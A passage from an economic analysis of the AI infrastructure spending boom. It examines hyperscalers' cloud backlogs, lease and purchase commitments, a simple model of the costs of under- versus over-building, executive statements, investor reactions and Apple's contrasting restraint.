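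The total grew 3.5-fold in a year, while Microsoft's quarterly revenue grew by 18%. In the April–June quarter alone, Microsoft added more than $130 billion of leases, compared with revenue of $90 billion. A rule based on current revenue can't explain commitments like these, particularly since some of the leases signed by March won't start until the financial year 2031.

Alphabet has promised even more, with $924 billion of purchase commitments, equal to about 1.8 years of revenue at the third quarter's pace. By the end of September 2026, it had also signed $130.5 billion of data center and energy leases that had not yet started (Rijo 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*).

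Only part of this will become capex, because the purchase commitments include electricity and video rights, and Alphabet will sell some of its chips to customers. The commitments still show that Alphabet expects to need far more capacity than it has now, or thinks it is worth paying to secure capacity before it knows whether it will need it.

Alphabet has also guaranteed up to $98.5 billion for other companies' data centers and power equipment. It may have to pay if the tenants of those data centers can't, so it bears some of the risk of weak demand even for data centers that aren't counted in its capex.

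### What customers have already ordered

Cloud companies could answer that they are simply filling orders. They report a backlog, which is the contracted revenue for services they have not yet delivered. The 2025 figures in this table come from S&P Global's *Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft charge ahead on AI capacity build-outs* (2025), and the 2026 AWS figure comes from 鲍.

| Company | September 2025 | September 2026 | Multiple |
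|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | $200 billion | $578 billion | 2.9 |
| Alphabet (only Google Cloud in 2025) | $155 billion | $568 billion | 3.7 |
| Microsoft | $392 billion | $677 billion | 1.7 |
| Total | $747 billion | $1,823 billion | 2.4 |

Orders have grown faster than capex, and sales are also growing quickly. In the third quarter of 2026, revenue rose by 48% at Azure and 39% at AWS. Gerut (2026) reports growth of about 100% at Google Cloud in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said in July that even with $220 billion of capex, the company would not have enough capacity to meet demand in 2026. In October he told investors that customers were taking up capacity almost as fast as Amazon installed it, according to D'Innocenzio.

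This makes pure speculation unlikely, but a signed order doesn't necessarily reflect current demand. In 2025, OpenAI promised Oracle $60 billion a year, about eight times what OpenAI spent on all its compute in 2024. OpenAI would need that much only if its business grew enormously. A cloud company that builds to fill such an order is relying on the customer's forecast, and has to judge whether the customer will be able to pay.

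Oracle is the clearest example of this. Its backlog more than tripled to $455 billion in the quarter to August 2025, largely because of contracts with AI companies. Its capex then rose from $21 billion in financial year 2025 to an expected $65 billion in calendar 2026. Oracle seems to have ordered most of its equipment after customers signed. However, a single customer had promised to pay it almost as much per year as its total revenue in financial year 2026, which was $67 billion.

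Some customers also have close ties to their suppliers. Alphabet's backlog includes $16.8 billion, or 3% of the total, from Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google owns a minority stake. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in Anthropic, which accounts for up to 28% of their combined backlog if all its compute commitments outside its SpaceX contracts are with them.

Existing orders probably don't cover all the growth the companies are building for. If AWS takes in about $175 billion in 2026 and then grows by 40% a year, as Jassy predicts, its revenue in 2027 and 2028 will total nearly $590 billion. Its backlog is about that size, but some of those contracts must run beyond 2028, so part of the revenue Amazon expects must come from contracts customers haven't signed yet.

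Meta has no comparable backlog because it has not yet built a large cloud business, but it invests a larger share of its revenue than Amazon, Alphabet or Microsoft. In October it told investors that its AI model Muse was expensive to run. It expected to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, which would let the model become profitable once its sources of revenue had grown. Meta's spending therefore depends on forecasts of both costs and customers. Fitzgerald doubts that Meta knows which products the capacity is for.

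### The cost of building too little

In July 2024, an analyst asked Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, whether the company might build too much. Pichai replied that "the risk of under-investing is dramatically greater than the risk of over-investing", according to Fierce Network. He said surplus equipment would have a long useful life and Alphabet could use it in its other businesses.

This is a standard argument for investing more than the expected demand requires. Suppose a company thinks that demand could be anything between 100 and 300 units of capacity, with every value equally likely. It should keep building until:

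chance that demand exceeds capacity = cost of a surplus unit / (cost of a surplus unit + cost of a missing unit)

If a missing unit costs the company as much as a surplus one, it builds 200 units. If a missing unit costs four times as much, it builds 260, the number at which the chance of a shortage is one in five. The company will then probably have unused equipment even though it has not misjudged demand.

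Pichai's reasons apply to only part of what Alphabet buys. The company expects its data centers to last seven to 40 years, but it expects its servers and networking equipment, which make up most of its technical investment, to last only about six. Surplus chips can run Search and YouTube, but they may be obsolete before those services need them.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave similar reasons on the company's earnings call in October 2025. He wanted to build early enough to be ready if AI advanced as fast as the most optimistic forecasts. If it took longer, Meta could use the extra compute in its advertising and other existing businesses. In the worst case, he said, Meta would build more slowly until it needed all the capacity it already had.

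### Why an optimist may still hold back

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects much faster progress than most people do. Wachter and Wachter cite his forecast that the AI industry will spend "multiple trillions a year by 2028 or 2029" on infrastructure. Even so, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that Anthropic could not buy compute as if its most optimistic revenue forecast were certain.

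A lab has to commit to data centers a year or two before it uses them. Amodei described a lab that expects revenue of $1 trillion a year and buys enough compute to match. In his example, the lab would go bankrupt if revenue reached only $800 billion, and it might not survive if the full $1 trillion came a year late.

If a surplus unit costs such a lab four times as much as a missing one, the formula above tells it to build only 140 units. Even if Pichai and Amodei had the same forecast of demand, Pichai would therefore build almost twice as much. Unlike a young lab, Alphabet can absorb the loss from surplus units with its advertising profits.

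The risk of bankruptcy may be one reason why companies spend far less than GATE's planner. The planner can cut the whole world's consumption to pay for a mistake, and no lender can force it to close. Anthropic is cautious, but by October 2026 it had still committed well over $500 billion to compute. Wachter and Wachter assume that companies invest until they just break even, which would not capture the difference between how much compute Anthropic expects to need and how much it is willing to risk buying.

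Executives' statements are weak evidence on their own. Pichai and Zuckerberg were speaking to investors who worried about the cost, and a company that had copied its competitors would also want to sound as though it had weighed the risks. Amodei's caution could help explain why Anthropic had less compute than some of its rivals.

Pichai's answer deserves somewhat more weight because he gave it early. Alphabet spent $53 billion in 2024 and plans to spend about $200 billion in 2026, which is consistent with fearing a shortage more than a surplus. But he also said that failing to be "at the front" had a much larger downside. That downside depends partly on what competitors do, so his answer doesn't show how much Alphabet would invest without competitors.

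### What shareholders think

Managers have kept raising their budgets even when shareholders disliked it. Alphabet's share price dipped in July 2026 after the company raised its guidance and reported negative free cash flow (Kataria 2026, *Alphabet postQ*). In October, Alphabet kept its 2026 plans and repeated that capex would rise significantly in 2027. Its shares fell by more than 10% in after-hours trading (Love and Alba 2026, *Alphabet stock drops after profit and sales fall*). Amazon's shares fell by 7% the next day, although Jassy had assured investors that "we can fund this plan".

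Both companies whose shares fell had also reported weaker sales than analysts expected. Microsoft's shares rose by 9% in July on strong earnings, according to The Irish Times' *Microsoft signs $130bn in data centre leases* (2026). Investors seem to have judged the companies partly by their results, not only by their planned capex.

Alphabet did not become more cautious after July, which suggests that managers were not investing mainly to please shareholders. Alphabet's founders control a majority of the votes, as Zuckerberg does at Meta, so both companies can ignore a fall in the share price for longer than most.

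There is little statistical evidence yet on how companies set and revise their AI budgets. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) examined 510 large American companies from 2016 to 2025, using a language model to score their use of AI from 1 to 5 based on their annual filings. Technology companies with higher scores had a higher Tobin's q, which the study measures as market value divided by book value. A high q should encourage investment, because shareholders value a company's assets at more than they cost.

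But the scores had no significant link to capex. Yu and colleagues found that the surge in technology spending was limited to fewer than six companies over two years. They compared q with AI use, not data center spending, and they make no claims about causes. A study of the boom itself would have only about 15 observations, one for each of the five companies in 2024, 2025 and 2026, too few to separate the effects of share prices, cash flow and new AI models.

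### Apple's different choice

Apple shows that a large technology company could stay out of the boom. According to its annual reports, capex was between 2.4% and 3.1% of revenue in every financial year from 2022 to 2025. In 2025 it spent about $13 billion, less than a fifth of Meta's total, although Apple's revenue was twice Meta's. In the S&P 500 study, all of the "Magnificent Seven" large technology companies except Apple have received the highest score for AI use since 2023.

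Apple's capex has stayed closer to a fixed share of revenue than any hyperscaler's has. Apple may have kept to an old habit, or it may have decided that it could rent AI more cheaply than build it. In January 2026, it agreed to use Google's Gemini models in its Siri assistant, so some of the computing capacity that serves Apple's customers may appear in Alphabet's capex.

Apple also risks less by waiting because it doesn't sell cloud computing, so it would not lose business customers to Amazon or Microsoft if it ran short of data centers. Its restraint is consistent with a forecast that AI models will become cheap and easy to replace, but also with the view that the hyperscalers invest partly to keep their existing customers.
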